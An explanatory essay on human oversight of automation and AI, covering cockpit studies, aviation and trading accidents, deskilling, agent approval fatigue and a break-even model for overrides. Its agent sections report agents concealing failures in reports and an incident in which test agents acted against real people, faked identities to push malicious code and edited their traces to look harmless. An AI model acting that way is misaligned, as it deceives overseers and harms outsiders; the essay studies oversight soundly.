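| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Switch off the automatic approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 3 of 20 knew all three methods, 7 knew none, and 14 suggested at least one that would not work |
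| Activate a mode after entering new targets | 5 of 6 trainees and 2 of 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once |

The take-off question is an example of a partial intervention that can fail. The autothrottle controls engine thrust. Below 64 knots, it moves the throttle levers forward to take-off power, and if a pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again. From 64 knots onwards, it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back is therefore enough to reduce thrust at 70 knots, but at 40 knots the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle.

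When the experimenters asked the 16 pilots directly about the autothrottle, three realised they had left out a step. Two others were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who disconnected it immediately, one was following what seemed to be standard procedure without knowing the reason for it. Thirteen of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle controlled the aircraft during take-off. Three more could describe it afterwards but had not applied this knowledge when it mattered, which Sarter and Woods call "inert knowledge".

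The pilots only described what they would do, so the study doesn't show that 16 of 20 would have failed to stop. They might have felt the levers advancing and held them back, as some argued in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't understand the automation is unlikely to anticipate the need to hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose weaknesses they already suspected, so the percentages don't estimate how often pilots make such errors on real flights. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks.

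An override can change the autopilot's mode. At one point, the instructor pulled on the control column during an automatic climb. The autopilot stayed on but switched to a mode that held the climb rate set by the pull. The pilot then had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the altitude selected earlier. Someone who intends the pull as a brief correction may not realise that it has also replaced part of the plan.

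### From a surprise to a bad intervention

The handbook chapter *Automation Surprises* (1997), by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, brought this research together. Drawing on it, Woods and Sarter write in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

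A bad intervention can develop from these conditions in stages. While the operator is watching, the automation changes mode because it has reached a target or because an earlier input had an unexpected side effect. The operator misses the change and still believes the old mode is active. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the mode displays. They notice, for instance, that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left, and the operator makes a correction that would have been right in the old mode but may do nothing, or make matters worse, in the actual one.

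In the 737 study, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The main cue was that certain symbols had disappeared, and people are poor at noticing when something is missing. About half of the pilots could not say how the failure would affect the automation.

Time pressure makes each of these steps more likely to go wrong. Woods and Sarter observe that the need to monitor, communicate and find information grows as a situation gets worse. If using the automation also takes work, that work tends to arrive when the operator is busiest. The operator may then have to diagnose the automation and the original problem at once.

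These surprises do not usually lead to bad outcomes. Woods and Sarter found that most breakdowns between crews and automation had no significant consequences, because pilots recovered or knew which features to avoid. Accidents happened only when several other things also went wrong, such as fatigue, weak teamwork, or a late or rough transfer of control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise argues that the variability of human behaviour is indispensable, and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. People who study only the failures miss the times when an operator improvised successfully.

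Researchers disagree about what causes the surprise. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts an explanation based on the individual's thinking with one based on how people and technology make sense of a situation together. Better training should help most if the main problem is what the pilot fails to know or notice, but if the problem is how the crew and the machine exchange information, a well-trained pilot will still struggle with a poor display. The 737 results fit both explanations, because the pilots had gaps in their knowledge and the displays gave them little chance to discover those gaps.

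### Stopping more slowly

Even a person who is paying attention and understands the machine may act more slowly when sharing control with it. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, which they presented to the Cognitive Science Society. A later version, *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, reports a sample of 40 people.

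Bissett described the experiment on the podcast Remaining Human. Participants pressed a force-sensitive space bar to follow a target on a screen, much as a driver presses a pedal to hold a speed. When the screen turned red, they had to stop. In some parts, the researchers told them that an AI would usually, but not always, stop for them. They then stopped significantly more slowly, even when the AI did not intervene. Bissett said the slowing was large and appeared in nearly every participant.

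The design rules out some obvious explanations for the slowing, since participants had nothing else to look at and the key's readings showed that they were still doing the task. The actual cause is less clear. Bissett thinks that sharing control impairs people's ability to stop an action, but concedes that neglect might play a part. Someone who has been told that a machine usually stops might reasonably wait a moment to see whether it will. If so, higher stakes or a different instruction might remove much of the effect.

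The effect may not be specific to machines either. *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* (Siri, Abubshait and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people were slower or worse at stopping when they shared a task with another person. An overseer who shares responsibility with a colleague could therefore have a similar problem.

The shared arrangement isn't necessarily more dangerous just because people stop more slowly, since the machine often stops sooner than a person would. Suppose an automatic brake handles 90 of every 100 emergencies and reacts 0.3 seconds faster than the driver would alone. In the other ten, the driver reacts 0.3 seconds later than usual. The average reaction is still 0.24 seconds faster, but the arrangement could still cause more harm if those ten emergencies were much more dangerous than the rest. Bissett makes the same general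 point and says that the result is not a reason to remove partial automation from cars.

### Losing the skill

The effects described so far can appear within minutes, but Bainbridge also warned of a slower loss of skill. People retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, so skilled operators get worse, and newcomers may never become skilled. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, applies this to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any. Such a lawyer might get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

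The best-known measurement of this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to spot adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

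The obvious explanation is that doctors who had become used to the tool searched less well without it, but the study was observational, and critics pointed out that other things had also changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, lower than the rate without AI in the first. That could mean that the doctors' own searching had deteriorated, but heavier workloads or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

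Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but developed a habit, such as relying on the tool to direct their gaze, that might be easier to reverse. The study measured how well doctors found adenomas unaided. It did not test whether they had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is what an overseer has to do.

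How people use an AI assistant may matter more than whether they have one. *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, describes an experiment in which people solved problems with an AI assistant. The share of problems solved fell most among those who asked it for direct solutions, while those who asked only for hints or clarifications did as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated or more able.

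### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because prolonged use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and expertise needed to oversee it. They blame this decline on how companies build and deploy agents. They want to keep human overseers and support them better.

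A person using an agent is trying to get something done while also checking whether each step is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, tool commands and reasoning faster than anyone can properly review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. This leads to *approval fatigue*, in which users keep granting permission but give little thought to each request. They then understand the task less well when a decision does need their judgement. Their ability to judge requests also declines, because the agent does the work that would have kept their skills up.

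Research on agents supports parts of this account. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also reported feeling distant from code they have to review. These findings show that overseers take shortcuts and can lose track of the work, but not that overseeing agents has made anyone less capable.

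The claim about lasting decline relies mostly on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence largely from older automation, chatbots and other AI tools, including an essay-writing study that measured brain connectivity. Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent as it edits files for an hour. The analogy is reasonable, since both take away practice, but it doesn't show how fast or how much an agent's overseer would decline. Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop in which approvals from tired overseers could train agents to discourage scrutiny.

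Approval fatigue is also hard to detect from approval rates. If a developer rejects 10% of an agent's requests in January and 2% in June, the developer may have stopped reading them, or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the requests, which would help distinguish these explanations. If the developer still caught 90% of the planted errors in June, fatigue probably would not explain the fall in rejections.

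Agents could surprise people less often than autopilots do, because a user can ask an agent what it is doing and why, and the agent can ask the user what an ambiguous instruction means. The pilots in Woods and Sarter's research had similar questions about their automation but had no way to ask it. An agent may also give good advice, as Grigorev's did before he overruled it.

An agent's explanation of its actions can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A cockpit display may be hard to interpret, but it doesn't give a fluent but wrong explanation of why the aircraft is descending. Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should.

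Many agents can also be paused without immediate danger, unlike an aircraft in flight. Their overseers can then take the 15 to 30 minutes that the operators Bainbridge described used to understand what the plant was doing. This advantage disappears if the overseers approve the next step without looking, or if the agent has already done something irreversible.

The other major difference is that an agent has no fixed list of modes. Coding tools have a few explicit settings, such as whether the agent must ask permission before acting, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the files it can see, its plan and what it has done so far. An airline can in principle teach pilots every autothrottle mode, but nobody can list all the sequences of actions that a general-purpose agent might take.

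Strictly speaking, mode confusion applies only to an agent's explicit settings, but an input's effect can also depend on other hidden state. Grigorev's instruction to remove the duplicates became dangerous in this way once the agent had replaced the state file. The 737 pilots faced a similar problem with the throttle levers, but the levers' effect changed at a known speed, 64 knots. Grigorev had no manual that described when the effect of the instruction would change.

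Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan as an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The cockpit evidence partly supports both sides. Experienced 737 pilots forgot to activate modes far less often than trainees, so practice helped with everyday tasks. But Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the two groups on the aborted take-off, which pilots seldom face. If the same pattern holds for agents, people who use them daily will learn to handle common failures but remain unprepared for rare ones.

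## What do accidents and rescues show?

Accident investigators reconstruct what people and machines did, often second by second. Their reconstructions can be used to judge what would probably have happened if the people had acted differently. An accident supports the weak claim in full only if the partial intervention was worse than both leaving the automation alone and stopping it or taking over completely. These comparisons are judgements, and some are much more certain than others.

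### Olympic Airways Flight 3838

On 14 September 1999, Olympic Airways was flying a Dassault Falcon 900B business jet from Athens to Bucharest for the Greek government, with ten passengers and three crew on board. Romania's Civil Aviation Inspectorate, in its *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000), traced part of the accident to the climb out of Athens, when a warning light labelled PITCH FEEL came on.

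The light was for a device that makes the control column stiffer as the aircraft goes faster. At high speed, a small movement of the column has a large effect, so the column should be harder to move. The device had failed in its low-speed position, which left the column too easy to move. The captain disconnected the autopilot, tested the column by hand for about ten seconds, judged the forces normal and re-engaged the autopilot. The checklist did not explain how to tell which way the device had failed. The light had also come on during earlier flights, and ground engineers had told the crew not to expect any problem.

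About an hour after take-off, the aircraft was descending at 332 knots towards 15,000 feet, where the crew had set the autopilot to level off. Just before it got there, a controller cleared it to continue to 5,000 feet. The crew probably entered the new altitude just as the autopilot began to level off. That would have switched the autopilot to a basic mode that held the nose at a fixed angle, so the aircraft kept descending.

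The captain had just been telling the flight attendant when they would land. In the Inspectorate's most probable scenario, he noticed that the aircraft wasn't levelling off and pulled back gently on the column, perhaps to help the autopilot along. The next few seconds went like this:

- The autopilot countered the pull, as it would a gust, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
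- The captain felt the column getting heavier and pulled harder.
- The pull drove the autopilot's motor faster than its safety monitor allowed, and the first of the aircraft's two autopilots disconnected.
- The resistance dropped suddenly by about 10 decanewtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, so the captain's pull moved the column back quickly.
- The second autopilot engaged, met the captain's force in the opposite direction and disconnected about half a second after the first.

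The captain was now flying by hand at high speed with a column that moved too easily. In the next 24 seconds the aircraft pitched up and down ten times, with accelerations between +4.7 g and −3.26 g, well outside its manoeuvring limits of +2.6 g and −1 g. The swings threw people and loose objects around the cabin and killed seven passengers, none of whom had fastened their seat belts. The crew reduced thrust, and as the speed fell the captain regained control by holding a steady pull on the column. The aircraft landed normally, with almost no structural damage.

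The Inspectorate named four causes: poor assessment of the risk from the failed device, the crew's overriding of the autopilot, inappropriate control inputs that led to pilot-induced oscillation, and unfastened seat belts. It calculated that the force that moved the column to 14 degrees during the first swing would have moved it to only about 4 degrees with a working device. The failure therefore greatly increased the gain of the captain's corrections, and high gain is one of the conditions that make such swings grow.

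Doing nothing would almost certainly have been harmless. The controller had already cleared the aircraft to 5,000 feet, and the Inspectorate found that both autopilots were working as designed. A full takeover is a little harder to judge. If the captain had disconnected the autopilot before pulling, there would have been no conflict over the tail and no sudden release, but he would still have been flying at 332 knots with a column that was too light. He had handled the light column without trouble earlier, but at only 247 knots. The override was probably worse than both alternatives, so the accident fully supports the weak claim.

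The pilots also had a safe way to intervene partially. A Falcon pilot can hold down a button on the control wheel, fly the aircraft to a new pitch or rate of descent and release the button, and the autopilot then holds the new setting. Even after the autopilots had disconnected, letting go of the column might have stopped the swings. In certification tests at higher speeds, the swings died away as soon as pilots let go of the controls.

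The captain knew neither the autopilot's mode nor the failed device's state. Habit may also have contributed, since he had 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737-400 and 270 on the Falcon. On the 737, as in the simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pulling the column changes what the autopilot does without disconnecting it. The Inspectorate suggested that this experience, or a moment's distraction, might explain the override.

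Investigators disagreed about how much the override mattered. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported that a leaked Greek investigation had named the failed device as the primary cause. Less than a month later, another Falcon 900B had a similar upset while descending towards Grand Rapids, Michigan. Its co-pilot pulled back to level off at 355 knots without disconnecting the autopilot, and the aircraft swung repeatedly between +3.3 g and −1.2 g. Aviation Accident Summaries reports that inspectors found nothing wrong with the aircraft beforehand. An override can therefore start the oscillation even when the device is working. The milder swings over Michigan fit the Inspectorate's view that the failed device made the upset on Flight 3838 worse, but the two flights differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much worse.

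### China Airlines Flight 140

The pilot and autopilot opposed each other for a few seconds on the Falcon, and for about half a minute on China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, on the night of 26 April 1994.

The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of them switched on both autopilots, probably to get back onto the approach path. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in that mode.

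The first officer kept pushing the column forward to descend, on the captain's instructions, while the autopilots tried to climb. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode it did not. The push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, but the autopilots responded by turning the whole stabiliser the other way. The stabiliser has about three times the elevators' area. The two effects cancelled out for a while, so the aircraft flew level and then began to descend. This hid how far out of balance it had become. The stabiliser moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.3 degrees.

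The first officer disconnected the autopilots 31 seconds after they came on, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust. The extra thrust pushed the nose up further because the engines hung below the wings. The captain then took the controls without knowing the stabiliser's position. Soon afterwards, the captain gave up on landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

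If the crew had let the autopilots fly the go-around, the aircraft would probably have climbed away normally, and the crew could have tried to land again. Disconnecting the autopilots early would probably have been safe too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Airbus 300B4-622R*, reports that the investigators believed a crew who understood the override would have disconnected the autopilot and continued by hand, avoiding the accident. This case also fully supports the weak claim.

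However, it shows that the safety of a full takeover depends on the state of the machine at that moment. The captain took over completely, with the automation disconnected, but by then the elevators could no longer overcome the stabiliser. Any comparison of partial intervention with full takeover therefore has to specify when the takeover happens.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) lists twelve contributing factors, including the crew's poor understanding of the override, unclear manuals, a late takeover and the lack of a direct warning that the stabiliser and elevators were working against each other. The crew could have checked the trim wheels, but these were outside their normal view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. A sound that normally signals stabiliser movement was inactive because the autopilot was on.

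Nobody knows exactly what the captain believed, but the Commission's analysis, republished as the *Nagoya Accident Report* (2022), offers three possibilities. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, may have thought that the first officer had disengaged go-around mode, or may have expected to be able to overpower the autopilot because of experience on the Boeing 747. In each case, the captain would not have known the mode or how it behaved. The crew also did not know the state of the stabiliser.

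Ten months earlier, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. This would have turned the long override into a takeover. Airbus classified the change as recommended, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. Disconnecting under force can also be dangerous. In the Falcon accident, the autopilots did disconnect this way, and the sudden release started the swings, so the Romanian Inspectorate asked for autopilots that disconnect without a jolt.

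### The collision at Überlingen

A human and an automatic system can also give people contradictory instructions. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend, killing all 71 people on board.

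Instructions from either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the controller had said nothing, both crews would probably have followed TCAS and moved apart. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

This supports the weak claim, though less neatly than the two cockpit cases. The controller was doing routine work, not trying to correct the automation, and an earlier human instruction would also have prevented the emergency. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested.

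The people involved lacked coordination. BFU found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews had no consistent guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The controller also had little chance to discover that TCAS and the controller's instructions conflicted. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew did not report their TCAS instruction to climb at all, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In the same article, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

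That rule gives a machine priority over a human in one narrow task, for a reason specific to that task. TCAS coordinates its instructions to both aircraft, but the controller had instructed only one and did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, staff at the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital tried to repair a trading system while it was still sending orders. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fault to an incomplete software update. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still had a disused function, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it.

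When customers' orders arrived with this flag, the eighth server kept sending buy and sell orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

During those 45 minutes, the staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But those servers still had the old function, so removing the new code caused new orders with the flag to activate the old function on all eight servers instead of one.

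Leaving the seven servers alone would have kept the fault on one machine. Shutting down the whole order system would have ended the faulty trading, but it would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders. Removing the code was worse than either, so this is probably the clearest support outside aviation for the weak claim. That support is limited to the one step, because someone had to intervene eventually to stop the eighth server from trading. It's unclear how much of the $460 million loss came from the removal.

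The staff did not know which code was running where. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned. Given what the staff did not know, a full stop was the better option in hindsight, but nobody had prepared them to choose it.

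### Stopping all of a market or parts of it

A related question is how much to stop. The market halts of 6 May 2010 and 24 August 2015 are evidence about partial stops but not about human judgement, because they were automatic.

During the sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading for five seconds in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The contract traded only on that exchange, so the pause applied to all of its buyers and sellers. Its price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But trading in individual shares continued during the pause, and some later traded at absurd prices, including one cent.

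On 24 August 2015, exchanges' rules halted trading in individual securities whenever their prices moved too far too quickly. Nearly 1,300 halts affected 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). A fund's value depends on the shares it holds. With some of those shares halted and others still trading, dealers struggled to work out what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

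The contrast suggests that stopping one part of a system can make the remaining parts harder to judge. The 2015 halts were not coordinated between securities whose prices depended on each other. But the contrast doesn't fully support the weak claim. Without any halts, prices in 2015 might have fallen further, and nobody knows whether pausing the whole market would have calmed traders or alarmed them. The two days also began differently, so the stopping rules are only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

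### Rescues

In the best-known rescue, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in 1983 when a computerised early-warning system reported a US missile launch. He believed the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. He was right, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes his decision as risky.

Petrov's intervention was partial because he rejected one output while the warning system kept running. Rejecting the alarm was probably better than passing it on, but how much better is uncertain, because his superiors might also have doubted it. Switching off the whole system would have removed the false alarm and any warning of a real attack. The good outcome doesn't prove that the decision rule was good, because the missiles might have been real.

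In a more recent rescue, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered on 28 July 2026 that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 test runs and included 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

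In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The refusal was a partial intervention that helped. It blocked one action but left the agent running, and the maintainer could not stop it. Without the refusal, the malicious code could have entered software that other people used. Stopping the agent completely would have been better still, and AISI did so after its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI has found no evidence of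 real-world harm.

The maintainer had an advantage over the pilots and the Knight staff because a proposed code change waits until someone approves it. The maintainer could examine it without also controlling a moving system, and refusing it left the project in a safe state. Even so, AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. In another case, a member of the public who was suspicious of some code opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

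Routine flights provide far more cases than accidents and rescues do. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a US working group of regulators and industry representatives, estimates that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. At that rate, crews would manage malfunctions on about 200,000 of every million flights, while fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident.

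Crews don't prevent an accident in each of these 200,000 cases, because most malfunctions are minor and many would cause no harm if ignored. In other cases the crew follows a checklist or switches the faulty equipment off, which provides little evidence about correcting automation that stays on. Still, the figure shows how unrepresentative Flight 3838 and Flight 140 are of what happens when pilots respond to a fault.

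### Why accident files cannot give a rate

Five accidents and two rescues do not show that intervention usually fails, because investigators examine crashes, while successful corrections usually leave little or no record.

A partial intervention worked during Flight 3838. While the autopilot was flying at cruising altitude, a warning light indicated that the aircraft was out of balance in roll. The captain adjusted the trim and the light went out. This is on record only because people died later in the same flight.

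The effect on a collection of reports can be enormous. Let h be the true share of interventions that do harm, and let k be how many times more likely a harmful intervention is to enter the files than a helpful one. If f is the share of harmful interventions in the files, then

f / (1 − f) = k × h / (1 − h)

Suppose a file contains ten harmful interventions and ten helpful ones, so f is one half. If harmful interventions are 1,000 times as likely as helpful ones to enter the file (k = 1,000), the true share of harmful ones is about 0.1%. If they are ten times as likely (k = 10), it is about 9%. The twenty reports are consistent with both shares, and collecting more reports of the same kind would not help, because k cannot be estimated from the file.

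Harmful interventions can also go unrecorded. The FAA describes three earlier flights, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, on which crews of similar Airbus aircraft overrode the autopilot and drove the stabiliser out of balance. All three crews recovered, though the 1991 aircraft first reached a pitch of about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled repeatedly. If a crew had overridden the autopilot for only a few seconds, the same conflict might have caused nothing worth reporting.

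Nobody counted the harmless overrides, so we can't conclude from these three incidents and the Nagoya crash that one override in four is fatal. Some harmless overrides were part of normal operation. For example, pilots could push or pull the column to assist the autopilot while the aircraft was capturing its approach path. The Japanese Commission thought that using this function might have misled the Nagoya crew about what they could do in go-around mode.

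Even a fatal accident can leave a poor record of the intervention. Flight 3838's cockpit voice recorder was faulty and recorded nothing. Its data recorder stored the control column's position only once a second, too slowly to register several of the captain's movements, so investigators reconstructed them from autopilot data and computer simulations. Nobody has a reason to make that effort after an uneventful flight.

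Famous rescues are also a biased sample. People remember Petrov because the stakes were high and his judgement was right, but they would forget an officer who dismissed a minor false alarm. Someone who studied only famous rescues would overestimate how often human judgement succeeds, while someone who read only accident reports would underestimate it.

A case from September 2026 shows how little may be recorded about a rescue. Keating recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident had almost started a war. The report did not explain how the error was discovered.

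## Do people improve on AI decisions when they override them?

In experiments, researchers know which of the AI's outputs were correct and can record every override, including those that accident files leave out because nobody would have reported them. In most of these experiments, an AI gives an answer and a person accepts or replaces it. This is simpler than flying an aircraft or supervising an agent, because nothing else changes while the person decides, but that simplicity lets researchers work out exactly when overriding helps.

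### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI is wrong in a share e of its outputs. A person overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and gets the right answer in a share r of those overrides. The person also overrides a share f of the correct outputs and makes them wrong. These are *false overrides*. Oversight lowers the error rate only if it repairs more errors than it creates:

e·h·r > (1 − e)·f

In a yes-or-no decision, r is 1 because replacing a wrong answer always gives the right one. When there are many possible wrong answers, as when choosing a drug dose, r is lower.

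The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs when a person overrides 60% of the AI's errors (h = 0.6), repairs 80% of those (r = 0.8), and also overrides 2% of the correct outputs. The last column gives the value of f at which oversight stops helping.

| AI error rate | AI's errors | Errors repaired | Errors created | Errors left | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 480 | 180 | 700 | 5.3% |
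| 5% | 500 | 240 | 190 | 450 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 48 | 198 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 | 0.05% |

The same person removes 30% of a poor AI's errors but multiplies a very good AI's errors by about 20. The person is equally skilled in both cases, but in the last row the AI has only ten errors to correct and 9,990 correct outputs that the person might wrongly change.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If an AI error that stays in place does harm C_A and a false override does harm C_F, oversight lowers expected harm only if

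e·h·r·C_A > (1 − e)·f·C_F

Whether overrides help can change in either direction when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose an AI approves payments, 1% of those it approves are fraudulent, and a clerk with the skills above can block payments the AI has approved. The clerk stops 48 frauds and blocks 198 genuine payments, so the clerk adds more errors than they remove. But if a fraud costs ten times as much as a blocked genuine payment, the clerk prevents 480 units of harm and adds 198. The clerk reduces total harm when a fraud costs more than about four times as much as a blocked genuine payment.

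Suppose the AI runs a production line and 5% of its decisions are wrong. An overseer corrects 240 errors and creates 190 by overriding correct decisions, leaving 50 fewer errors overall. But if each false override stops the line and does twice as much harm as an ordinary AI error, the overseer prevents 240 units of harm and adds 380.

### Skill and readiness to override

A person can raise h simply by becoming more suspicious, but f then rises too. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates this readiness to override from the skill of telling wrong outputs from correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, the two quantities are

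d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

c = −½·[Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 2. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how different wrong and correct outputs look to the person. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before overriding.

Someone who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 2.5% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2.2. According to the table, that is just enough to break even when 5% of outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, a person who still catches 60% of them needs a d′ of about 2.8 to break even. The overseer therefore needs more skill as the AI improves.

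The alternative is to override less often. The best policy is to override only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = (1 − e)/e × (loss from a false override) / (gain from a justified override)

If the loss and the gain are equal, β is 19 when 5% of outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad should leave them all alone, and can do so without increasing the error rate. So when overrides increase the error rate, the overseer is stepping in more readily than their skill justifies. Better information could raise d′, and a stricter rule for stepping in would raise c. Either might solve the problem.

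An accuracy score alone can't show which remedy an overseer needs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, notes that judges who become more accurate may be better at telling good outputs from bad or may just be more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring an AI as signal detection. They list poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in attention or training among the reasons people miss relevant cues.

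People can be too ready to override in some cases and too reluctant in others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. Underweighting the AI's predictions tends to produce false overrides. But people also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which lets its confident mistakes through.

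### Helping people and helping the AI

Studies of people working with AI often mix up whether AI advice helps people and whether human overrides improve the AI's decisions. The first question requires comparing the joint performance of the person and the AI with that of the person alone, while the second requires a comparison with the AI alone. Many experiments leave out the second comparison, which is the one needed to decide whether people should be able to override an AI.

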